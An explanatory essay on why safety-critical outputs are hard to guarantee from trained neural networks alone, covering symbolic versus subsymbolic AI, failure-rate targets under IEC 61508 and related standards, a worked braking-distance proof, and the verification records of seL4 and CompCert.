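# Why it is hard to guarantee safety-critical outputs from purely subsymbolic learning systems

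## Symbolic systems, subsymbolic systems and the safety argument

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs fall into two broad families. A symbolic system consists of parts that each have a stated meaning, such as rules, logical formulas or the steps of a plan. A subsymbolic system gets its behaviour from a large collection of numbers, none of which has a stated meaning of its own. Neural networks are the standard example, and most of the AI that has drawn public attention over the past decade or so, from image recognition to chatbots, consists mainly of neural networks trained on data.

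Some outputs of a computer system have to be correct because an error can do harm, such as the command that brakes a car or the dose that a medical pump delivers. It is hard to show in advance that a trained network will get such outputs right, whereas a person or a small program can check a symbolic derivation line by line. Several researchers therefore conclude that safety-critical outputs should not depend on a trained network alone. Their argument is about what anyone can justifiably claim about a network before it goes into use, so it applies even to a network that is right nearly every time.

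### Parts with a meaning and parts without

Platzer (2024), in *Intersymbolic AI*, illustrates the symbolic family with a small inference about rain:

(rain → wet) ∧ ¬wet → ¬rain

The arrow stands for "if … then", ∧ for "and", and ¬ for "not". In words, if it rains, the road is wet; the road is not wet; so it is not raining. This is easy to check, because rain or no rain can combine with a wet or a dry road in only four ways. Both premises are true only when there is no rain and the road is dry. The conclusion is also true in that case, so true premises never lead to a false conclusion. The check does not depend on what rain is or what counts as a wet road. But the formula cannot establish that the road is dry. In a car, that fact has to come from something like a camera image, which Platzer would have a neural network interpret.

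One layer of such a network computes

x′ = f(Ax + b)

Here x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. A is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and f is a fixed simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two inputs are 0.5 and 0.1, their weights are 0.8 and −1.3, and the offset is 0.2. The sum is 0.4 − 0.13 + 0.2 = 0.47, which f leaves unchanged and which becomes an input to the next layer. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but nobody can say what the −1.3 represents. According to Platzer, the largest language models of 2024 had up to a trillion such weights.

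A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights in A and the offsets in b. It uses a set of examples, each an input paired with the output that people expect, such as a photograph labelled "raining" or "not raining". The program runs an example through the layers and measures how far the result is from the label. It then works backwards from the last layer to calculate whether a small increase in each weight or offset would raise or lower the error. This procedure, called backpropagation, computes the partial derivatives of the error. The program shifts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process over the whole set many times.

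Training sets the numbers to whatever fits the examples, which may not match the concept people had in mind. Platzer notes that if all the photographs of rain were taken at night and all the others during the day, the network can learn to detect darkness and still label every one correctly. It will then mislabel a daytime storm. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those it was trained or tested on.

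Some symbolic systems learn their rules from data instead of having them written by hand. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020), a survey of work that combines symbolic and subsymbolic systems, cites a long line of such programs, of which decision trees are the best known. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb distinguish the two families by how they represent concepts: a symbolic program has a separate identifier for each concept, while a deep network spreads a concept over a list of continuous values.

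A network can also be neural without being subsymbolic. In *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025) translate logical formulas directly into the weights of a small network. They prove that the network's "energy", a number computed for each of its states, is lowest for exactly those combinations of true and false values that satisfy the formulas. Because a reader can recover the formulas from the weights, the usual complaint about uninterpretable numbers does not apply to this network, though it does apply to large networks shaped by training alone.

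### What each family does well

Platzer compares symbolic and subsymbolic systems, treating logic as the purest form of symbolic system and neural networks as typical subsymbolic ones. The great strength of logic is soundness, which means that it draws only true conclusions from true premises. A search for a proof may fail, but any proof it finds justifies its conclusion. The proof also serves as an explanation, since every symbol in it has a meaning. Platzer's examples include a safety proof for ACAS X, the US aviation regulator's collision-avoidance system, and the work on it also uncovered bugs in the system.

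Symbolic systems require a lot of human work. The rules of logic are the same for every subject, so people must write down the facts of each application as premises. This is very hard for everyday knowledge because its rules have exceptions. For example, we can conclude that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, but not if Tweety is a penguin, unless the penguin has a jet pack. Extra computing power is of limited help, because a search that follows the wrong strategy gets no closer to a proof by running longer. People often have to intervene on large problems. Platzer doubts that the proof of the Kepler conjecture, a 400-year-old problem about packing spheres, could have succeeded without human help.

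Neural networks have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Training is automatic, improves with more computation, and produces programs for tasks such as image recognition that people have found extremely hard to write by hand. It needs what Platzer calls absurd amounts of data, though it tolerates some errors in them. The main attraction is that nobody has to program the behaviour explicitly, but this is also the drawback for safety, because nobody can then read off what the behaviour is. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, describes the resulting failures as hard to anticipate, whereas symbolic systems fail in situations their rules don't cover. It credits Marvin Minsky with observing in 1991 that each method succeeds where the other fails.

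Platzer's list credits symbolic AI with "high accuracy and precision". This refers to the accuracy of the step from premises to conclusion, so the comparison does not imply that symbolic systems are right more often. For example, a logic program without a camera model cannot tell whether a photograph shows rain, while a trained network may do this very well.

### Being right and being shown to be right

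Showing that a system is correct requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system's outputs must satisfy. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples that a system must never enter an unsafe state, or must reach a desired state within a given time. A guarantee is a justified claim that the specification holds for every input within stated assumptions. Testing on samples gives only an estimate. If a system met the specification in 9,990 of 10,000 trials, it probably meets it about that often under similar conditions.

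Two controllers for a car's brakes could give identical commands in every situation that ever arises, and so have identical safety records. Engineers might derive the first from a model of the car and prove that it always stops the car in time if the model is accurate. The second might be a trained network that has passed a long series of trials but has no such proof. A regulator who must decide the day before launch cannot see the future safety records and has to rely on what the engineers know about each controller that day.

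Examples leave such a gap for a logical reason. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb observe that one instance is enough to establish that some object has a property, but a learner would in theory have to see every object to learn that all of them have it. The same asymmetry applies to people examining the learning system. The claim that it never enters an unsafe state covers all cases, so one bad run refutes it. Good runs add support but can't prove the claim unless they cover every possibility.

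A correct answer does not by itself establish that a system used the intended reasoning, as Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. Tran and colleagues therefore ask for "reasoning guarantees of correctness" instead of the benchmark scores the field usually reports.

### The argument in steps

None of these authors sets the safety argument out in numbered form. Pieced together from their work, it runs as follows.

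1. Some outputs of a computer system must be correct, because an error can harm people, animals or other software agents.
2. Someone must be able to justify the claim that those outputs are correct before the system goes into use, and for all its operating conditions, meaning the range of situations in which it has to work.
3. A purely subsymbolic system gives no such justification at the level needed.
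4. A symbolic derivation does give one, relative to its premises.
5. So such outputs should not rest on a purely subsymbolic system alone.

The conclusion follows from the first three steps. Step 4 adds that there is an alternative to either accepting an unjustified risk or not building the machine. The phrase "relative to its premises" matters because a valid derivation from false or incomplete premises can still mislead.

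Platzer's cases all concern machines that move: cars, delivery drones, robots and aircraft. Marra and colleagues widen the scope by noting that software actions and influence on people also affect the world. The scope can also include animals without a new technical premise, as long as we accept that harm to them counts.

Step 2 is a norm, and no experiment could confirm it. Platzer describes how hard it becomes to justify that a vehicle is safe once its behaviour comes from data instead of a programmer's intent, but he assumes that somebody owes that justification. A critic could reply that society accepts many things on a good record alone. The strength of that reply depends on how bad an error would be and how long a record one can collect before errors start to kill people.

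Most of the technical dispute is about step 3. Its defensible reading is that a trained network does not come with a justification, and that the methods for constructing one from outside often fall short of what the use requires. Chiatti and colleagues describe requirements on deep networks as "notoriously difficult to check", with guarantees that often depend on simplified assumptions or heavy computation. The stronger claim, that nobody can ever prove anything about a trained network, is false. Neural network verification consists of proofs that a trained network meets a specification for every input in a given set, and Platzer himself lists a method that establishes the safety of neural controllers entirely before launch.

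Platzer also argues that, in principle, someone who can only run a continuous system and record its numerical outputs can obtain at most statistical guarantees, even if the system is fairly well-behaved. This limit applies to black-box access, whereas a network's developer can inspect its weights. The result is therefore an argument against relying on testing for a guarantee, but not against analyzing the weights mathematically.

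### Who holds the argument, and how strongly

Platzer gives the strongest version of the argument, writing that purely data-driven technologies "fundamentally lack the guarantees and predictions required" for the safe operation of machines that act in the physical world. He says this in a perspective piece and does not prove it. His field is symbolic proof about such machines, and he acknowledges that his own experience slants his selection of examples. He proposes combining symbolic and subsymbolic methods, using the symbolic ones where correctness is crucial.

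In 2020 d'Avila Garcez and Lamb took a milder position, endorsing the view that a trustworthy AI system needs a sound reasoning layer together with deep learning. By trust they meant explanation and performance on unfamiliar inputs as much as safety. By 2026 both had joined Chiatti and colleagues in a stronger claim, that symbolic approaches to assurance "will remain essential". The support for "essential" is weak, consisting of one preprint by Barman and colleagues on why memory systems organised by meaning must sometimes forget or recall falsely. Even if that result is correct, a conclusion about safety assurances for neural systems in general requires several more steps, which Chiatti and colleagues do not supply.

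In *Neurosymbolic AI*, Sheth, Roy and Gaur (2023) argue that systems used in healthcare, criminal justice or driving should contain explicit knowledge, so that an auditor can trace how inputs led to a decision and check it against guidelines. They report that a mental-health assistant built this way reached 70% expert satisfaction, compared with 47% for a pipeline built around a language model of that period. But experts can be satisfied with an incorrect answer, and an audit trail can accurately record a wrong decision, so their case supports accountability after the fact better than it supports step 4.

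Sun (2026) partly disagrees in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that symbolic reasoning makes up for information that a simplified model has left out, so machines with richer models need less of it. For example, a crossing used only by autonomous vehicles, each with a detailed picture of the traffic, would not need a traffic light. Pedestrians would still need one, and so would regulators, who cannot legislate over the internal numbers of a network. Sun therefore expects symbols to move from the inside of AI systems to the boundary with people, where people use them for specification and verification. This undercuts the idea that a safe machine must reason in symbols, but it does little to weaken the safety argument, which depends on what people can justify.

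### What "purely" excludes

A chatbot takes in and puts out words, which are symbols, but it is not a symbolic system, because everything in between is arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Some of the steps are more elaborate than f(Ax + b), but they too depend on trained weights that individually have no stated meaning. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb discuss a classification by the computer scientist Henry Kautz in which ordinary deep learning with symbolic inputs and outputs is the first and weakest type of neural-symbolic combination. They add that some would consider it a stretch to call this a combination at all.

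A language model that can call other programs is no longer purely subsymbolic. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (van Krieken, 2024) calls ChatGPT with plugins and tools "a clear example of a neurosymbolic reasoning system", meaning a hybrid of the two families. Sheth and colleagues classify language models that pass tasks to a mathematics solver in the same way. Such hybrids are now common. Marra and colleagues describe solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers (programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules) as already central to the leading AI models. If one of these systems solves a hard mathematical problem, its success is therefore weak evidence against step 3, unless we know that it used no symbolic tool.

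The label "hybrid" reveals little about a system's safety. Marra and colleagues note that developers use symbolic tools in training as well as in operation. A model that was trained on answers approved by a proof checker, but now runs without the checker, produces its outputs from its weights alone, so for those outputs it is purely subsymbolic. Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. Rewards and penalties in training push a model towards the desired behaviour but do not guarantee it on future inputs.

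Even with the tool present, the guarantee may cover less than the user assumes. A language model can send a solver the wrong problem, or receive the right result and misreport it. Chiatti and colleagues call both the choice of tool and the use of its results "often brittle". The guarantee is stronger if the system releases an output only after a symbolic component has checked that output against a specification. It therefore makes more sense to apply the word "purely" to single outputs than to whole products, and to ask whether each safety-critical output passes a symbolic check before release. According to Marra and colleagues, it is still an open research question when guarantees for individual components combine into a guarantee for the whole system.

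## Which outputs must be correct, and how rarely they may be wrong

For decades, engineers who build aircraft, trains and chemical plants have had to meet the demand that some outputs must be correct. They usually set a limit on how often a dangerous failure may happen, rather than requiring that none ever does, and must then justify the claim that their machine stays within that limit.

### Who can come to harm

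Outputs are usually safety-critical because errors in them could harm people. A pump that delivers ten times the prescribed dose can kill a patient, so its dose command has to be right. Other safety-critical outputs are harder to recognise. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) mentions an analysis by Jatho and colleagues of a machine-learning system that monitors prescription drugs. The analysis found previously unrecognised hazards in how the software and the people around it work together. Whether a warning on a patient's record can hurt anyone depends on what doctors and pharmacists do with it.

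Some outputs are safety-critical for animals, such as those of the camera systems that some wind farms use to protect eagles. A trained image classifier decides whether an approaching bird is an eagle and, if so, the system stops the turbine. If the classifier misses an eagle, the blades may kill the bird. If it mistakes a crow for an eagle, the operator loses some electricity. Somebody has to decide how many misses are acceptable, and the usual definitions of harm offer little help. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US study of learned components in dangerous machines, defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment. Under that definition, a dairy cow is property and a wild eagle is part of the environment. A hazard analysis that followed it exactly could record an injured cow only as a cost to the farmer.

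Software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, matter mostly because they pass their outputs to one another. Suppose one agent reads a child's weight from a scanned record as 80 kg instead of 8.0 kg. A second agent multiplies that weight by the correct dose per kilogram, and a third sends the result to the pump. The second and third agents do what their specifications require, yet the child gets ten times the right dose. In the standard vocabulary that Bloomfield and Rushby set out, the first agent's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. They add that complex systems often fail even when every component works as required, because nobody foresaw how the components would interact. Their examples include the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

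The damage can also be to the agent itself, for instance if a false message leads it to delete its own files or pay the wrong account. The National Academies' definition can cover this as damage to the owner's property. The safety argument doesn't depend on whether an agent could have interests of its own.

### Tolerable risk

The National Academies define risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. Reactor meltdowns, which almost never happen, and car crashes, which happen daily, can both be serious risks. No system has zero risk, so engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to settle on a tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given setting. A system counts as safe when its risk is below that level.

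The accepted level of risk varies with the setting. An air force may accept a risk in an aircraft that an airline could not accept in the same model, and the Wright brothers accepted more risk than any passenger would today. In commercial aviation, the accepted level has become very low. The National Academies cite an industry figure of 0.11 per million flights for the risk of dying on a jet in 2022. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

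"Must be correct" can therefore mean that a property has been proved, such as that the pump's program never commands a dose above the limit the doctor entered. It can also mean that the failure rate is bounded, for example at less than one dangerous overdose in ten million hours of use. The proof covers every input within its assumptions, but a sensor can still break. A bound on the failure rate takes in the whole machine, including broken sensors, though it allows some failures. Most dangerous machines need some guarantees of each kind.

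The safety argument requires a justified bound on how often outputs may be wrong, which is weaker than perfection, so the fact that no machine is perfect does not refute it. Bloomfield and Rushby call the process of justifying such a claim "assurance", and they insist that it is not the same as improving a system's reliability. Since a bound is enough, anyone who rejects a network merely because nobody has proved it faultless is asking for more than safety engineers ask of other components.

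### Integrity levels

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) expresses tolerable risk numerically in its standard IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). The standard applies to electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting a valve when the pressure gets too high. Engineers estimate how much a safety function must reduce risk, then assign it one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest.

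Each level corresponds to a range of permitted failure rates. *Functional Safety*, a university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), lists all the ranges. The unit for the failure rate depends on how often the plant or vehicle needs the function.

| Level | Failures per demand, if demands come less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are more frequent or continuous |
| --- | --- | --- |
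| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Lundteigen gives the example of a function with a failure probability of 0.005 per demand, which is in the SIL 2 range. It may fail once in 200 demands. If dangerous pressure builds up once a year, the function reduces the accident rate from one a year to about one in 200 years.

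For a single safety system, the IEC allows no claim of fewer than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour or 10⁻⁵ per demand. It explains that these limits represent what relatively complex systems can achieve at present, though people often quote the hourly limit as a target that the best systems beat. That limit is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous running. Some industries don't use SIL 4 at all because they consider it unrealistic, according to Lundteigen, though many railway signalling functions comply with it.

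The standard separates random failures, such as a worn-out part, from systematic ones, which come from a mistake in the specification or design and recur whenever the same conditions do. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic. The IEC concedes that nobody can in general put a probability on systematic failures, but it lets engineers treat the target as met if they have followed all of the standard's requirements, which cover matters such as design, testing and programming tools. When a manufacturer says that a program meets SIL 3, the claim is therefore based on how people developed the program rather than on a measured failure rate.

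Nobody has measured a failure rate of one in a billion for ordinary safety software either, and its errors, like a neural network's, are mostly systematic. Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, note that a trained network can be fully deterministic, giving the same output whenever it gets the same input. But engineers can compare each piece of ordinary code with a written specification, so careful development gives them reason to expect failures to be rare. They have no such specification for a network's weights, so following the same procedures justifies much less confidence.

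Other industries have their own scales. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues list ASIL A to D for cars and DAL E to A for aircraft, with the strictest level last in each. Aviation doesn't use IEC 61508 as its reference standard, so the National Academies are speaking loosely when they cite an aircraft's electronic flight controls as an example of SIL 4.

### Targets for aircraft and cars

In aviation, a failure that would prevent a commercial aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole working life of all aircraft of that type. The numerical target comes from this requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby put that working life at between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each. The larger figure gives 1.5 billion flight hours, and less than one failure in that time means a rate of just under 10⁻⁹ per hour. The smaller figure gives a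 limit about ten times looser. Regulators also require that no single fault can cause such a failure.

There is no settled figure for cars. Bloomfield and Rushby start from US roads, where about 40,000 people die each year and the fatal accident rate is a little over 10 per billion miles. They suggest that one death per billion miles might seem a reasonable target for self-driving cars, which would make them about ten times safer than human drivers. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. They round this to 10⁻⁷, which is about three times more lenient.

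They doubt that the public would accept it. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, observed that Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the victim under a Cruise self-driving taxi, which dragged the victim for several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, probably in part because it initially responded poorly to the accident. If society wants self-driving cars to be 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers, the target becomes 3 × 10⁻⁹ or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour, which is close to the aviation figure or stricter.

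The aircraft figure limits a type of failure, while the car figure limits deaths, and a car can fail dangerously many times before anyone dies. To turn the limit on deaths into a limit for the braking software, a carmaker has to estimate how often a failure to brake leads to a death. The choice of target also affects whether anyone can show that the car meets it, since no feasible amount of test driving could confirm the strictest of these rates.

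### Ninety-five percent and one in a billion

The National Academies compare these targets with the accuracy of image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to compare such classifiers, an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent. They say the safety standard for software enables critical subsystems to have failure rates below 10⁻⁹. They call the gap between 95 and 99.99999999 percent "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues make the same comparison using an accuracy of 99 percent.

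The success rate of 99.99999999 percent is an arithmetic error, because it corresponds to a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰, ten times stricter than the 10⁻⁹ the committee had just given. IEC 61508 also sets 10⁻⁹ as the lowest failure rate anyone may claim, so a critical subsystem is not supposed to be below it. Neither error affects the point much, because the gap is very large either way.

The units affect the gap more, because the 5 percent is a rate per image and the 10⁻⁹ is a rate per hour. Suppose a car's camera takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. A classifier with a 5 percent error rate would misclassify 1,800 of them. If each of those errors were a dangerous failure, the classifier would need an error rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image to meet the target, and the gap would be far wider than the committee's.

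But most of the 1,800 errors are harmless. It rarely matters if the car takes a van for a truck, or misses a pedestrian in one image and finds her in the next. A network that misses her once will probably miss her again, though, because successive images show the same woman in the same coat and the same light. If the errors were independent, a classifier that misses 5 percent of pedestrians would miss the same one ten times in a row with a probability of about 10⁻¹³, and there would be hardly any gap left. To get from errors per image to failures per hour, engineers have to know which errors are dangerous, how errors cluster, and what the car's other sensors would catch, and a benchmark score includes none of this information.

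The comparison therefore shows only that a high score on a set of test images can't justify a claim about failures per billion hours. The committee's stronger claim, that statistical learning alone can't close the gap, is an expert judgement that the two percentages don't establish. That claim also doesn't rule out closing the gap by combining learning with other methods. The committee recommends designing machines to make decisions under uncertain perception, and mentions adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to ordinary cameras. With such measures, a car could in principle meet a target that its image classifier misses by a wide margin.

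### Outputs with an exact rule and outputs without one

Some safety-critical outputs must obey an exact rule. Suppose a drug has a maximum dose of 15 mg per kilogram and a child weighs 20 kg. Any command above 300 mg is wrong, and a few lines of code can detect it. Engineers can aim to prove that the system never breaks such a rule. But the rule covers only part of what matters. A dose of 250 mg passes the check even if the child needed 100 mg or a different drug.

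A diagnosis from an image has no such rule, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels amount to a tumour. The closest thing to a specification is a set of images labelled by doctors, and Lundteigen observes that a specification given through training data is vaguer than an explicit one. It's also hard to tell which situations the data cover. The National Academies point out that every image is quite far from every other when compared pixel by pixel, so "similar to the training images" has no clear meaning. A developer can estimate how often the system agrees with the doctors on images like those in the test, but can't prove that it recognises tumours.

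A symbolic program would have the same problem, because proving it correct also requires a specification. The safety argument is therefore strongest for outputs with an exact rule, where there is a checkable alternative to the network. For outputs without an exact rule, it is a reason not to let much depend on a single classification.

Many machines combine the two types. A self-driving car's program can calculate whether the car will stop in time from its speed, the grip of the road and the distance to the obstacle, but it can't use similar arithmetic to tell whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian or a shadow. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this as a central difficulty, since even a simple safety check on the car usually depends on the positions of other road users, which only a learned component can provide.

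### What the rules ask of learned components

Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting artificial intelligence. This reading is based on the properties that safety software should have under the standard, including a correct specification, freedom from built-in design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. Each of these is harder to establish for a trained network. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues make the weaker claim that the older standards do not recommend artificial intelligence.

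Ordinary software once met similar resistance. Before the 1980s, according to Lundteigen, safety systems used electromechanical relays, which engineers could inspect and understand. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers objected that software was less transparent, harder to verify and able to hide faults for a long time. These controllers are now standard equipment, so we shouldn't rule out that neural networks will follow the same path. But engineers still required verification, and they developed certified tools and restricted programming languages to make it possible. The standard's guidance is still to avoid features that are difficult to verify, such as pointers and recursion. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues found in 2023 that no development method for learned components had general acceptance.

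Standards bodies have since been trying to supply one. In January 2024 they published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. iTeh's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a catalogue summary, lists the uses of AI the report covers. A learned component may perform a safety function itself, control equipment while a conventional safety function guards against its errors, or help engineers design a safety function. Of these, the second fits the conclusion of the safety argument, because the safety-critical output does not depend on the network alone.

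A technical report offers information and advice, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to contain requirements. These cover the same uses as the report and apply together with existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for the first part from the German standards institute, DIN. Work was still going on in 2026, and the comment period for a committee draft of the part with worked examples closed that April, according to *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, the entry from the Serbian standards institute, ISS.

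The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to these requirements. A draft of its scope on the website of the British standards body BSI sorts software into technology classes. In TR 5469, class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II is AI for which those standards are not enough but suitable extra methods exist, and class III is AI for which no such methods are known. The draft allows class I, allows class II only with the additional requirements of TS 22440, and does not mention class III. It will therefore matter which class a large network falls into, since a developer who can't name adequate methods would have no route to compliance through this clause. *Standards Development*, a page from the 61508 Association, an industry group that follows the revision, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2010 text remains current until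 the new edition is published.

Carmakers have had their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, since late 2024. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), a trade article, says that it requires developers to define the conditions in which a learned component may operate, document the quality and origin of the training data, and show that the component behaves safely across a representative range of real situations. A trained network can be deterministic, so the article is misleading when it says that new rules are needed because older standards assume deterministic software. New rules are needed because carmakers lack a written specification of what the network should do with each input. The new requirements replace part of that specification with evidence about data and performance, so the justification relies less on proof and more on estimates from samples.

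Aviation's counterpart is ED-324/ARP6983, a process standard for machine-learned components that European and American industry bodies have worked on together. The European Union's AI Act covers a much wider range of products and is less exact. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but it sets no maximum failure rate. The EU has postponed the start of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

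## What a symbolic derivation guarantees, and where the guarantee stops

Braking for a stationary obstacle is an output with an exact rule. The short arithmetic behind the rule shows what an engineer gains from a proof and how a car with a proved braking rule can still crash.

Suppose the car travels at speed v and its brakes start to work after a reaction time t. The car covers vt in that time. The brakes then slow it at a constant rate b, so it stops after another v/b seconds. Its speed falls evenly from v to zero, which makes the average v/2, and so it covers v/2 × v/b = v²/(2b) while braking. The whole stopping distance is

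d = vt + v²/(2b)

With v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), t = 0.5 s and b = 5 m/s², d is 10 + 40 = 50 m. A rule that triggers the brakes 50 m from the obstacle therefore stops the car just in time.

### One proof for every case

The derivation has five premises: the car goes no faster than 20 m/s, the brakes respond within half a second, they slow the car by at least 5 m/s², the obstacle stays where it is, and the car measures the distance correctly. The remaining steps are algebra. Each step is sound, meaning that no numbers make one line true and the next line false, so the whole derivation is sound. A reader can therefore check it one line at a time without knowing how it was produced. A proof checker can do the same with proofs too long for anyone to read.

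The result covers all cases at once because the letters stand for any values. The distance d grows with speed v and response time t and shrinks as braking strength b grows, so a proof for the worst permitted values also covers every lower speed, quicker response and stronger brake. No series of test drives could cover all these combinations, because there are infinitely many.

Attempting a proof also exposes gaps in a design. Suppose the car measures the distance ten times a second. At one measurement the obstacle is 51 m away, so the brakes stay off. By the next, the car has moved 2 m and the obstacle is 49 m away, which is 1 m too close. An engineer who tries to prove the rule for this controller will get stuck, because the proof requires braking to start by 50 m and the controller doesn't ensure that. Counting the tenth of a second between measurements as reaction time fixes the problem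 by raising d to 52 m.

### The same proof on ice

On ice the brakes may slow the car at only 2 m/s². The stopping distance is then 10 + 100 = 110 m, so a car that triggers its brakes 50 m from the obstacle hits it. After the reaction time it has 40 m left to brake. Over that distance v² falls from 400 to 400 − 2 × 2 × 40 = 240, so the car hits the obstacle at about 15.5 m/s, or 56 km/h. The proof is still valid, because it shows only that the car stops in time if the brakes can slow it at 5 m/s², which they can't do on this road.

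The engineers could assume b = 2 m/s² everywhere. The car would then brake 110 m before every obstacle, even on dry roads, and it would still crash on slicker ice where the brakes achieve only 1 m/s². Alternatively, the car could estimate the road's grip and adjust b, but then its safety would depend on the estimate. Either way, someone has to justify a claim about the road, which logic alone can't do. The derivation does give the engineers a short list of claims to justify, and investigators can check the same claims after a crash.

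### A kernel with a proof

The most thorough application of this method to ordinary software is probably seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so an error in it can corrupt everything else on the machine. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reported a proof that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes and nothing else. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some 600 lines of assembly code were correct. It covered about 7,500 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that built the kernel.

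Klein and colleagues worked with three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification defines the effect of each request a program can make, a more detailed one adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is the version that runs. To connect two levels, they defined which states of the lower level match which states of the upper. They then proved that whenever the lower level takes a step from a matching state, the upper level permits a step that ends in a matching state. Since this holds for every step, the C code cannot do anything the abstract specification rules out. They assumed that programs running on the kernel could change their own memory in any way, so the proof also covers faulty or malicious programs.

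Student projects and a port to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in seL4's C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification uncovered another 144. An earlier stage of the work had led to some 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of which fixed mistakes in the algorithms or the design. The seL4 project itself reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. It also acknowledges small defects over the same period in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about compiler and hardware.

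Researchers can sometimes prove what they first had to assume. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, the seL4 team later proved that the compiler had translated the kernel correctly for two processor families. Users of those versions no longer have to trust the compiler, but they still have to trust the processor.

In early 2018 researchers disclosed that this trust was misplaced for many processors. To save time, a processor carries out instructions before it has established whether the program may execute them, and discards the results if it may not. This leaves traces in the processor's fast memory that an attacker can use to read secrets. Trustworthy Systems' *Crisis* acknowledged that one such flaw, Meltdown, affected seL4 and that the kernel was vulnerable to another, Spectre. The mathematics was not at fault, since *Comprehensive Formal Verification of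 an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) had already warned that the proof of confidentiality did not cover leaks through timing, because none of its models included time.

### Bugs around the proofs

CompCert is a compiler that translates C code into machine instructions, with a proof that the translation preserves what the code does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it against its unverified competitors. They generated random C programs with their tool, Csmith, compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong.

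*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) summarizes tests of 11 compilers that found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. None of CompCert's bugs were in the middle part of the compiler, which rearranges a program to make it faster, although every other compiler had errors there. At least one of CompCert's bugs arose because its formal model of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler could emit a number that didn't fit. By early 2011, a newer version of CompCert was the only compiler in which the testing tool Csmith could find no wrong translations, after about six years of processor time.

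Fonseca and colleagues then looked for bugs in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several servers hold copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent, even when messages get lost or a server crashes. Programmers often get such protocols wrong. Over more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues read the code, wrote test cases and tested the servers with duplicated packets, failed disk writes and similar faults, and they found 16 bugs.

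| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer that connects the verified code to disk and network | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | A check on a client program tested a condition that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, the build tool reported that the program had passed |
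| Protocol | 0 | |

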